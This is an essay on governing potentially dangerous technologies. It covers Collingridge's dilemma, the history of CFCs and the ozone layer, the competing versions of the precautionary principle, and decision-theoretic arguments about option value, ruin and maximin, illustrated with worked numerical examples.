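# Precaution, Control and the Limits of Control in Governing Powerful Technology

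## Deciding about a technology before its harms are known

Technology governance is the work of deciding who may develop and use a technology, and on what conditions. The hardest cases are technologies that could do very great harm, because conclusive evidence may come only when the harm occurs. Nuclear fission, genetic engineering, industrial chemicals and, more recently, advanced AI have all raised this problem. The literature describes three broad conditions for going ahead. A developer might have to rule out serious harm beforehand (precaution), show that someone can keep the technology within bounds and stop it (control), or make sure that people can survive and repair its failures (accepting limits on control). Which condition makes sense depends largely on what people know when they have to decide, and their knowledge can be incomplete in different ways.

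### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on a century of case studies of hazards such as asbestos, distinguishes between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know all the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. American coal-fired power stations come close to this. Nobody can predict which people their smoke will kill, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites an estimate of 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004. A regulator can weigh such estimates against the cost of reducing the smoke.

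Under uncertainty, people can describe the possible outcomes but have no adequate basis for assigning them probabilities. Before physicists began colliding heavy nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and at CERN near Geneva, a few experts thought it worth assessing whether a collision might set off a runaway process that would destroy the Earth. Others called the idea remote or impossible. Both groups knew what the bad outcome was, but comparisons with better-known processes gave at best a very weak upper limit on its likelihood. The boundary between risk and uncertainty is open to dispute, because a strict Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, will assign a probability to almost anything.

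Ignorance means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Doctors prescribed diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, without any idea that it could harm their patients' children. Risk assessment creates false reassurance in such cases because it covers only the harms that people have already identified. The European Environment Agency distinguishes two kinds of ignorance, which call for different remedies. If the relevant facts are known somewhere in society but have not reached the people deciding, better communication can fix the problem. If nobody knows them, the agency can recommend only research and a more varied and adaptable choice of technologies.

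### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting to learn a technology's effects makes it harder to control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are plain, but the technology is entrenched because firms have invested in it, users have arranged their lives around it, and it has acquired defenders. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He recommended favoring decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply.

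Even if knowledge grows while the freedom to act shrinks, there may be a period in the middle with enough of both, so the two claims do not prove that control is impossible. Whether such a period exists depends on assumptions that Liebert and Schmidt's *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) groups under time, knowledge, and power and actors. Roughly, the dilemma requires that a technology's early stage be distinct from its late one, that its effects become knowable only through use, and that whoever could steer it at the start lose that power as others gain a stake. Liebert and Schmidt question all of these assumptions for present-day "technoscience", in which research and application merge. Genus and Stirling report a similar complaint from other critics, who find the split between early and late too simple and think there is room to correct a technology in mid-course.

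The historical record supports some of these doubts. The assumption that harms cannot be known early fails when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases whose chemistry is well understood. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts most of the major successes of environmental and safety regulation over four decades as such cases. Even in these cases, regulators usually acted late. They allowed millions of polluting cars onto the roads before controlling their emissions, which counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay.

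Civil aviation and nuclear power instead challenge the assumption about power. Engineers cannot fully calculate how such complex systems will fail, but a limited number of competent organisations run them, safeguards come in several layers, and hardly anyone objects in principle to strict rules. Scientific research is also comparatively easy to restrain, even when its dangers are very hard to estimate. In the early 1970s biologists held back some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) while experts assessed the danger, and funding agencies strongly influenced what happened next. According to the article, these good outcomes prove little, because a few decades without catastrophe are only limited evidence about rare catastrophes, and the research cases may have been gambles that happened to succeed.

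The dilemma is most severe when harm works through a mechanism nobody has identified, when harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is so loosely defined that regulators struggle to say what they are regulating. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a textbook case of the first.

### Chlorofluorocarbons, 1930 to 1987

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people, catch fire or explode when they leaked. General Motors, which had a refrigerator business, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find a replacement. Kettering recalled in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*, that the new gas must not burn, poison or irritate, and should not be expensive. Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne tested candidates for boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other physical properties, and dichlorodifluoromethane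 did well on all of them, according to Invention & Technology. It also left laboratory animals unharmed, according to Salem Press. A joint company of General Motors and Du Pont began making it in December 1930 under the name Freon.

This was responsible work, and it removed a danger from people's kitchens. The gases were then also used as propellants in spray cans, as solvents and in foam. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, puts production of the two main CFCs at about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 and more than 800,000 tonnes in 1974.

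The harm came about as follows. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over years they drift up into the stratosphere, some 15 to 50 kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light of a kind absent lower down splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). The chlorine attacks ozone (O₃), a form of oxygen that shields life on land from radiation that damages DNA:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

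ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can react again, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy ozone for years.

No test available in 1930 would have revealed the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer. Midgley tested the gas with flames and laboratory animals at ground level, where the conditions that cause the damage do not exist. A chemist might have shone hard ultraviolet light on the gas in a flask and noticed free chlorine, but would have had no reason to think of the ozone layer. The basic theory of how ozone forms and decays in the stratosphere dates from 1930, and the possibility that human activity could introduce substances that speed up the decay became a serious research subject only in the 1960s and early 1970s. A cautious trial release would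 not have helped either. Nobody could measure CFCs in the open air until the British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector sensitive to about one part in a trillion, and scientists did not confirm a worldwide loss of ozone by measurement until 1988, after decades of mass production. The stability that made the gas safe in the kitchen also allowed it to reach the stratosphere, so more thorough testing of the usual kind would only have increased confidence in it.

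Lovelock found CFCs in the air all the way to Antarctica on a voyage that began in 1971. He was using them to trace air currents and, like everyone else, saw no threat in them. F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, read his results and in 1973 suggested that a new colleague, Mario Molina, work out where the gases eventually went. The work took four months, nearly all of it spent with published papers, because other chemists had already measured the reactions involved. People were less ignorant by then than in 1930, because the facts had been published, but nobody had put them together.

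Molina and Rowland published their prediction in 1974. Manufacturers disputed every step of it, though Du Pont said it would stop production if credible evidence of harm appeared. The United States banned CFCs in nonessential sprays in December 1978. Governments agreed a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set binding limits on production. The Open University notes that the negotiators agreed before there was evidence linking the hole to CFCs.

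Thirteen years from first warning to treaty is fast by the standards of environmental law. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) modelled a faster response, in which the world began in 1975 to adopt substitutes and better servicing practices that they judged to have been feasible then. Ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would have peaked about 20% lower and returned to its 1980 level about 20 years sooner. The ozone hole would have been smaller but would still have formed. The exact figures depend on which substitutes the researchers chose, with the benefit of hindsight. They say they are not criticising the governments of the day, which faced real scientific doubt and had no credible estimate of the costs. The finding that the hole would have formed anyway seems sturdier, because it follows mostly from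 the lifetimes of the gases, about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched in the economy. CFCs proved fairly easy to replace there, but those already in the atmosphere by 1974 would persist for decades.

### Three answers to one question

Precaution, control and accepting limits on control each set conditions that must be met before a developer goes ahead, and the CFC case shows how much those conditions differ in practice.

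Precaution means restricting an activity because it may cause serious harm, before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. The developer must first rule out serious and irreversible harm, to a standard that varies between versions of the precautionary principle. A precautionary regulator in 1930 could not have asked about ozone, but she could have asked about features that make any unforeseen harm worse. The European Environment Agency argues that CFCs had several: they were new to nature, they persisted, and they would spread everywhere, so any problem would take many years to go away. On those grounds she might have allowed sealed refrigerators and refused spray cans, which release their whole contents and by 1976 accounted for more than half of CFC sales. This is easier to see now than it was then, because many harmless substances are also new and long-lasting, and refusing CFCs altogether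 would have kept ammonia and sulphur dioxide in people's homes. In 1974 she could have made a far more definite demand, that producers end avoidable releases because of the predicted damage to ozone unless they could show the prediction was wrong. Du Pont's offer instead put the burden of proof on those who predicted the harm.

Control is the standing ability to keep a technology's behaviour, users or spread within chosen bounds, and to stop it. A developer with such control may proceed even with a dangerous technology. In 1930 CFCs were produced in one country and under patent, so they would have looked very easy to control. But closing a factory does not remove gas already in the air, so control would also have required leak-tight machines and the recovery of gas from scrapped ones. By 1974 producers outside the United States had overtaken those inside it, and no single government could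 halt the trade. Control then required common limits on production and a way to check that countries kept to them. Such checks are still needed. Schummer mentions a 2018 finding that CFC-11 emissions from eastern Asia had been rising since 2012, apparently in breach of the treaty.

People who accept limits on control believe that no one can foresee or prevent every failure, so developers must build and introduce a technology in ways that keep failures survivable and correctable. In 1930, someone with this view would have asked General Motors and Du Pont to expand in steps, keep other refrigerants in development, and pay somebody to find out where the gas went. She would not have expected Midgley to discover the harm at that point. In 1974, she would have pressed for a quick move to substitutes such as HCFC-22, which was already in production.

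Whether the story supports this last approach is debatable. People did notice the mistake and change course, but they noticed it partly through luck. Lovelock was studying air currents, and for several years NASA's scientists seem to have taken their satellite's low ozone readings over Antarctica for measurement errors. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". The harm also continued after the decision was reversed and, on current estimates, will last until late this century.

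A regulator can combine the three conditions, as the governments that made the Montreal Protocol more or less did. They acted on a prediction before anyone had measured a worldwide loss, imposed a timetable for limiting production, and left room to tighten the rules as the science improved. They later tightened them several times.

The conditions can also conflict. Restricting a technology keeps people from learning through experience how it fails. Lovelock could trace CFCs around the world only because industry had already released so much of them. A technology is easiest to control when it runs in a few large, standardised facilities, as nuclear power does, but Genus and Stirling, following Collingridge, favour many small units because these leave more options open when a choice proves mistaken. The conflict is sharpest when nobody could survive or repair a failure. Building for recovery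 then offers no protection, and the only choices are to trust the controls or not to go ahead.

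## What the precautionary principle requires

People often sum up the precautionary principle as "better safe than sorry", which is too vague to settle any particular decision. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed that every version of it has the same three parts, which Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, set out and then criticise. A damage condition specifies the harm that an activity might cause. A knowledge condition specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the harm. A remedy specifies the response, which can be anything from a ban to money for research on alternatives. Together they make a conditional rule:

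If an activity might cause damage D, and the evidence for the link reaches standard K, then take measure R.

Changing any one part produces a different rule. Suppose a regulator is deciding about CFCs in 1974, just after Molina and Rowland published their prediction. Her rule could be that if a product could damage the ozone layer (D), and published chemistry supplies a plausible mechanism (K), producers must stop putting it in spray cans (R). That rule applies at once. If she changes only K, to require a measured worldwide loss of ozone, the rule has no effect until 1988. If she changes only R, to ban production altogether, refrigerator manufacturers also lose their coolant. If she widens D to any harm to human health, the rule also covers the poisonous refrigerants that CFCs replaced.

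The parts also constrain one another. Turner and Hartzell note that a very demanding knowledge condition stops the principle from applying under scientific uncertainty, which is where its supporters want to use it. They see a similar tension between the knowledge condition and the remedy, because a regulator has to understand how the harm would come about to pick the most effective measure, and she often doesn't.

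### From *Vorsorge* to the European Commission

The principle took shape in West German environmental policy in the 1970s under the name *Vorsorge*, roughly "foresight" or "taking care in advance". The state was supposed to reduce pollution before it did damage, rather than wait for proof and clean up afterwards.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, gave precaution a moral basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). He argued that modern technology had extended the effects of human action across the planet and far into the future, and that people therefore had a duty to act only in ways compatible with the continued existence of genuine human life. Because nobody can confidently predict effects that far ahead, he proposed an ethical rule that people should give greater heed to "the prophecy of doom" than to "the prophecy of bliss".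 He held that people may gamble with what is their own but may not risk the existence of humanity, however large the possible gain.

Turner and Hartzell complain that Jonas does not say how much more heed to give gloomy forecasts than hopeful ones. Other critics worry that people who systematically discount good news will end up with false beliefs. One reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that science and regulation have different aims. Scientists would usually rather miss a real link for a while than announce a false one. Regulators may reasonably prefer to risk a false alarm, because treating a dangerous substance as safe can be disastrous. This reply answers the worry about false beliefs only if regulators treat the gloomy forecast as a basis for action and leave scientists free to keep testing whether it is true.

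Governments began writing precaution into international texts in the 1980s. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) traces the principle's first international recognition to the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. In 1987 the ministers responsible for the North Sea declared that protecting it from the most dangerous substances might require action before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. By 1990 they had promised to act on persistent, toxic substances even where no scientific evidence proved a causal link.

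The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from using gaps in the science "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which came from a meeting held by the Science and Environmental Health Network in January 1998, is more demanding. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment. The European Commission issued guidelines on the principle in 2000, partly to stop governments from using it as a cover for protecting their own industries.

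| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Take precautionary measures; the proponent carries the burden of proof; examine all alternatives, including no action |
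| European Commission, 2000 | Effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health that breach the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation that cannot settle the risk | Decide politically whether to act; keep any measure proportionate and open to review |

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that the precautionary principle has no universally accepted definition, and that interpretations differ mainly over how much uncertainty could prompt the authorities to act.

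### Four claims under one name

Much of the dispute about the principle arises because people run together four claims that a regulator could accept or reject separately.

The governments at Rio agreed that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. This rules out only one argument against precautions. As Turner and Hartzell point out, someone who takes no precautions still complies as long as he doesn't cite scientific uncertainty as his justification. He can say, for example, that precautions cost too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein dismisses such versions of the principle as trivial because he thinks everyone already accepts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this by pointing to many historical cases in which people used the lack of proof to argue against regulation. It also cites the philosopher Daniel Steel, who argues that anyone who takes the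 Rio claim seriously must give up decision procedures that need reliable probabilities to produce an answer. That seems right to me about procedure, but it leaves open what to decide.

A weaker version of this claim only permits precaution. Under the Biosafety Protocol of January 2000, which covers living modified organisms, a country may restrict an import despite scientific uncertainty, but the uncertainty does not oblige it to. This permission matters in trade law because World Trade Organization rules normally require scientific evidence for health restrictions on imports, though they allow provisional measures when that evidence is insufficient.

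The claim that uncertainty requires action is much stronger, and it is central to the Wingspread Statement. Turner and Hartzell object that the statement does not settle who must act or who pays. Researchers who develop a modified crop, farmers who plant it and shoppers who buy it all arguably contribute to the risk. The word "precautionary" is also vague. It could mean abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its extent, or arranging in advance to repair it, so a ban and a repair fund could both count. Protecting health can also conflict with protecting the environment, as when a new crop would feed hungry people but might damage the ecosystems around it.

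A separate claim concerns the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Regulators have traditionally allowed an activity until someone showed that it was harmful, but the Wingspread participants wanted its proponent to show that it was safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent has to prove safety only to a certain threshold, and it is a misconception that the principle requires proof beyond all doubt, as critics sometimes assume. That requirement would stop nearly everything. The strictness of the burden depends mostly on the threshold, because a company that must show its product is probably safe has a far easier task than one that must rule out every credible route to harm.

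The European Union already places the burden of proving safety on companies that sell medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before they reach the market. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. The European Commission allows regulators to reverse the burden case by case, but not as a general rule. One practical argument for reversal is that it rewards companies for investigating their own products, which they may prefer not to do when a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

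Some texts combine these claims without distinguishing them. Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) calls for the proponent to prove "harmlessness" whenever an activity potentially threatens health or the environment. Its next sentence repeats the Rio wording without "cost-effective" and applies only to serious or irreversible damage. A minor threat therefore shifts the burden of proof without triggering the rule against delay.

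Finally, some people understand precaution to mean comparing options by their worst outcomes, giving little or no weight to how likely those outcomes are, as in the decision rule called maximin. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a related rule, which excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that under rules of this kind, any increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit, unless the rules exempt very small increases or risks that remain insignificant. None of the three texts in the table contains such a rule. The Commission lets assessors assume the worst where data are missing, but it warns that several such assumptions together will exaggerate the real risk.

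### Proportionality

The Commission asks regulators to match their measures to the level of protection society has chosen. They should not aim for zero risk, and they should consider less restrictive measures that protect equally well. However, a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response.

Steel defines proportionality more exactly, by two tests. Consistency requires that a rule not forbid the measure it recommends. Efficiency requires the regulator to choose the least costly measure that passes the consistency test.

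In Steel's procedure, a regulator first picks a safety target and treats failure to meet it as the damage condition. She then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that keeps the rule consistent. Lowering the standard of evidence makes the rule apply to more threats, but also to more possible side effects of the remedy, so she must stop before the rule forbids its own remedy. The procedure does not specify the safety target, so two regulators could both follow it and impose very different restrictions.

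### One microbe, several verdicts

Suppose a company has developed a soil microbe that supplies crops with nitrogen and would save farmers $2 billion on fertiliser. The microbe multiplies and spreads between farms through wind and floodwater, so nobody could recall it. Biologists have described a plausible way it might permanently ruin a staple crop, which would cost $500 billion. They put the chance at 1 in 1,000 but admit it could be ten times higher or lower. The company could instead sell a dependent strain, which lacks several genes and dies unless farmers feed it a special nutrient. This strain would add $0.8 billion in costs, and all the evidence indicates that it would remove the danger.

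The Rio wording bars a ministry from delaying a requirement to use the dependent strain merely because the biologists have not proved their mechanism. The ministry may still approve the original microbe because it judges cheap fertiliser to be worth a 1 in 1,000 risk. Much also depends on what "cost-effective" means. The dependent strain qualifies if the phrase means the cheapest way of protecting the crop, but it might not if a measure must save more than it costs.

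Before the ministry approves the original microbe, the Wingspread Statement requires the company to make the case for safety, affected farmers to take part, and everyone to consider the dependent strain and the option of no release. If the ministry sets the threshold at a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, the original microbe fails on present evidence, but at 1 in 500 it would pass on the biologists' best estimate. The statement gives no reason to prefer either figure.

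Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ministry would begin with a scientific evaluation and then make a political judgment about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It might temporarily ban open release, have the company pay for trials in sealed greenhouses, and review the ban when the results came in. It could also require the dependent strain as a less restrictive alternative. Because the guidelines even allow it to decide against any binding measure, they affect its procedure more than its decision.

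Under Peterson's rule, if losing a staple crop is an outcome below the fixed level, the ministry must reject the original microbe, even if the odds of that loss are one in a billion. It might have to reject the dependent strain as well, since nobody can be certain that the strain won't regain its missing genes.

Steel's consistency test addresses that last problem. Suppose the ministry's target is to avoid any permanent loss of a staple crop. If a bare possibility of loss triggers the rule, it forbids the dependent strain, which is the remedy it was supposed to recommend. The ministry therefore raises the knowledge condition to require a scientifically plausible mechanism. Of the two products, only the original microbe meets that condition. Refusing both would also protect the crop, but it would cost farmers $2 billion in lost savings. The dependent strain costs $0.8 billion, so it is the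 more efficient precaution.

### Prevention and cost-benefit analysis

Prevention deals with harms whose causes and likelihood people understand well. Limits on smoke from coal-fired power stations are preventive. The treaty that governed European environmental policy in 2000 listed the precautionary principle and preventive action separately. A precautionary measure can become preventive as knowledge improves. Restrictions on CFCs, for example, were precautionary in 1974 and preventive once scientists had measured a worldwide loss of ozone. Likewise, if biologists had records of many thousands of similar microbes, and about one release in a thousand had ruined a crop, the ministry would face a known risk.

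The Commission distinguishes the precautionary principle from ordinary scientific caution. Toxicologists, for example, often estimate a safe dose for people by taking a dose that seems acceptable in animals and dividing it by 100. The Commission regards such safety factors as part of assessing a risk. It reserves the precautionary principle for the later decision about what to do when the data are too poor for a full assessment.

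Cost-benefit analysis puts a value on each outcome, multiplies it by its probability and compares the totals. With the biologists' best estimate, and ignoring any remaining risk from the dependent strain, the expected net benefits are:

Original microbe: $2 billion − (1/1,000 × $500 billion) = $1.5 billion

Dependent strain: $2 billion − $0.8 billion = $1.2 billion

By this analysis, the original microbe is therefore the better choice, although it was ruled out under Steel's method. But it becomes the worse choice if the chance of disaster is greater than 1 in 625, and the biologists' range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, releasing the original microbe has an expected net loss of $3 billion. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such uncertain odds as if they were the known odds of a casino.

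A careful analyst would report the whole range and could give extra weight to very large losses. Some economists and philosophers think this makes a separate precautionary principle unnecessary where probabilities are available. The Commission asks for an economic cost-benefit analysis where one is appropriate and feasible, but gives public health more weight than economic considerations. The methods still differ, because a cost-benefit analysis can justify risking the crop for a large enough saving on fertiliser, whereas under Steel's rule, once the ministry has adopted its safety target, costs affect only how it protects the crop.

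## Arguments for precaution when harm cannot be undone

The cost-benefit analysis of the soil microbe favoured the original strain on the biologists' best estimate, even though nobody could recall that strain after its release. It treated the ministry's decision as a single choice based on the evidence available. Defenders of precaution think this neglects what is special about an irreversible loss. Economists point to the value of waiting to learn more. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argue that small risks of total loss add up when people keep taking them, and some philosophers argue for guarding against the worst case when nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

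### Option value

A ministry that withholds approval of a self-spreading microbe can still approve it next year, but it cannot recall the microbe after release. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, studied decisions about building on wild land and showed that being able to change a decision has a value that standard cost-benefit analysis misses. Their argument assumes that people are uncertain about the consequences, that one of the choices is irreversible, and that people will learn something useful before they have to choose again. Under these conditions, comparing "go ahead now" with "never go ahead" leaves out the option of deciding later with better information. The argument holds even for someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

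Suppose a technology yields a gain of 10 if it is benign, which has a probability of 96%, and a loss of 200 if it is harmful. Deploying it now is worth

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6

Since 1.6 is more than zero, in a simple analysis, going ahead is better than refusing. But suppose a regulator can wait until researchers establish whether the technology is harmful. The delay cuts the gain from 10 to 9, but if the technology proves harmful, she can refuse it and lose nothing.

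| Choice | Result if benign (96%) | Result if harmful (4%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | +10 | −200 | 1.6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +9 | 0 | 8.64 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | +9 | −200 | 0.64 |
| Deploy now, with harm that people can correct | +10 | −20 | 8.8 |

Waiting to learn the truth is worth more than five times as much as deploying now. If she learns nothing from the delay, she runs the same 4% risk for a smaller reward, and would have done better to deploy at once. Irreversibility matters just as much. If people could limit the total loss to 20 by stopping and repairing the harm, deploying now would beat even a delay that reveals everything, and the same is true for losses up to 24. Delay is therefore the better choice when people learn something from it and the harm is irreversible.

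*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure the benefit of waiting. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's "quasi-option value" is the value of learning, given that the regulator waits. In the example it is 8.64 − 0.64 = 8. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck instead measure the net value of waiting, which is 8.64 − 1.6 = 7.04. The gap of 0.96 is the expected loss from the delay itself, so a regulator who quotes 8 as the benefit of waiting overstates it by that amount.

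Waiting for research can be worthwhile even though, as critics can fairly object, research rarely reveals the whole truth. If a study never raises a false alarm, it needs only a 12% chance of detecting a real harm to make waiting as good as deploying now. But that chance can be close to zero when nobody knows what to look for. Delaying CFCs for ten years in 1930 would probably have taught regulators nothing about ozone.

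People also learn about many technologies mainly by using them. The example allows only full deployment or none, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the theory's conclusions need modifying when intermediate levels of development are possible. Suppose waiting teaches nothing but a trial at one-tenth scale reveals the truth. If the harm is also one-tenth as large, starting with the trial is worth about 7.9, far more than full deployment or waiting. However, if a small release can do all the damage, as a self-spreading microbe might, the trial is worth only about 0.7, which is less than deploying fully at once. A small trial is therefore a good substitute for delay only if someone can contain it.

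A more awkward objection is that precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of spending on equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. If a government makes an industry spend billions on specialised plant and the threat turns out to be imaginary, the industry cannot recover the money. Option value may therefore favour delaying the regulation. The US Office of Management and Budget similarly suggested, in guidance in force until 2023, that agencies lacking data consider deferring a decision pending further study, though it added that delay also has costs.

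Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, so this objection is right that it does not automatically favour caution. In the example, the easier choice to undo is clearly waiting, since full learning would be worth the delay even if the gain fell from 10 to about 1.7. A medicine that would save lives this year is a harder case, because nobody can restore the lives lost while regulators study it.

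### Ruin

The loss of 200 in the example was large but finite, so a big enough gain could outweigh it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that some losses are different in kind. A gambler who loses part of his money can win it back, but one who loses everything has nothing left to bet. They call this ruin, and their argument about ruin on the scale of humanity or the living world goes roughly as follows:

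1. After ruin, no recovery is possible.
2. If a small risk of ruin is reasonable once, it is just as reasonable the next time, so people will go on taking it.
3. People who take a small risk of ruin often enough will almost certainly suffer it.
4. Because the loss lasts forever, it is in effect infinite, and no finite benefit can make up for even a small chance of it.
5. People should therefore not take an action suspected of carrying such a risk unless its safety is nearly certain, and those who propose it must show that it is safe.

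They intend this for a narrow class of cases. For harm that is local or recoverable, they recommend ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis. Precaution may still matter there, as they say it did in the early case against cigarettes, but people can weigh it against other considerations.

A small risk of ruin grows large when it is taken repeatedly. If each trial carries a probability *p* of ruin and the trials are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk, the chance of surviving is about 37% after 100 trials and below 1% after 500. With a risk of one in 10,000, it falls to about 37% after 10,000 trials. Repetition makes most gambles safer because good and bad results average out, but it makes these more dangerous because no later result can offset ruin.

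But repeated risks are not always independent. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, though they thought the chance exceptionally small. Suppose they had put it at 1%. If each explosion had carried its own 1% risk, the chance of surviving the 2,056 detonations that Baum counts after the first would have been about one in a billion. But the physicists were unsure about a single fact, whether such an explosion can ignite the air at all. If it cannot, the thousandth bomb is as safe in this respect as the first. The 1% would therefore have been roughly the risk of the whole series, except that later bombs were much larger (the biggest was some 2,500 times as powerful as the first).

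The arithmetic also assumes a constant risk. If people learn from each trial and halve the risk every time, starting at 1%, their chance of surviving forever is about 98%. Ruin is certain only if the risks don't shrink fast enough.

Taleb and colleagues could reply that the argument is about a policy, and that a society that accepts a 1% risk of ruin from one technology will accept it from the next. The dangers of a hundred unrelated technologies would not all depend on a single fact, so the chance of surviving all of them would again be about 37%. The argument seems to me most useful as a reason for a government to add up the risks of ruin it has already accepted before it accepts another. It does not show that any particular technology is too dangerous.

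If ruin were an infinite loss, even the slightest chance of it would outweigh any finite benefit. But if every option carries some chance of ruin, then every option has an infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them. Refusing a technology could also leave people without something they would need to survive a later disaster. And humanity will presumably not last forever, so its early end would be an enormous but finite loss, and the choice would depend on how likely ruin is under each option.

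Baum leaves more room for judgement, comparing the problem to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is ill and can't afford treatment might reasonably play. He argues that whether to risk catastrophe depends partly on how bad life would otherwise be. Taleb and colleagues condemn the claim that the world needs genetically modified (GM) crops to prevent famine, likening it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette.

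### Do GM crops belong in this class?

Taleb and colleagues contrast GM crops with nuclear power. A nuclear accident can do terrible damage, but engineers have studied the danger at length and the damage from a modest number of power plants stays local, so cost-benefit analysis makes sense. (They would want more caution about nuclear power on a very large scale.) GM crops can spread and crossbreed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate them, and nearly everyone eats them. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified.

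They also reject the common defence that farmers have always altered crops by breeding. Traditional breeders made small changes in one place at a time, and a bad variety usually died out before it had spread far. A seed company can put an engineered plant on a large share of the world's fields within a few years. In their statistical terms, the harm from traditional breeding has thin tails, meaning no single mistake can account for much of the total, while the harm from the modern system has fat tails, so one mistake can outweigh all the others together.

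These points show that harm from a GM crop could spread widely, but not that it could be ruinous. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can tell that a risk is systemic from how things are connected, without specifying how the harm would happen. That is a sensible way to choose what to examine closely, but it also covers many harmless things that spread widely.

Their account of the danger also combines genetic engineering with monoculture, the planting of one crop over huge areas. Their example of monoculture is the potato famine of the nineteenth century, which involved no genetic engineering. If uniformity is the main problem, limiting how much land any one variety may occupy would address it more directly than banning GM crops, and would cover conventional varieties too.

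Farmers and consumers have lived with these crops for many years. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the GM example "badly out of date" and warns that strict rules could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition, although he does not examine the biology. Taleb and colleagues partly answer the track record by arguing that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Even with a 1% annual risk of ruin, people would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 years. But the years of actual use are evidence against harms that would build up gradually or appear in some places first. On balance, GM crops as a whole seem to fit the ruin argument poorly. The argument would better fit a specific organism that spreads by itself and could cause permanent damage in a way biologists have described. Even the imaginary soil microbe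 threatened one staple crop, which is far less than ending human life.

### Maximin

According to the ruin argument, the loss is too great for probabilities to matter. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, instead applies when people don't have usable probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Option A will either bring you $100 or get you shot, and option B will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might prefer A, but Gardiner supposes that you don't know the odds.

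He does not recommend maximin for every decision. He borrows three conditions from John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- She cares little about what she could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options she rejects could have outcomes that she cannot accept.

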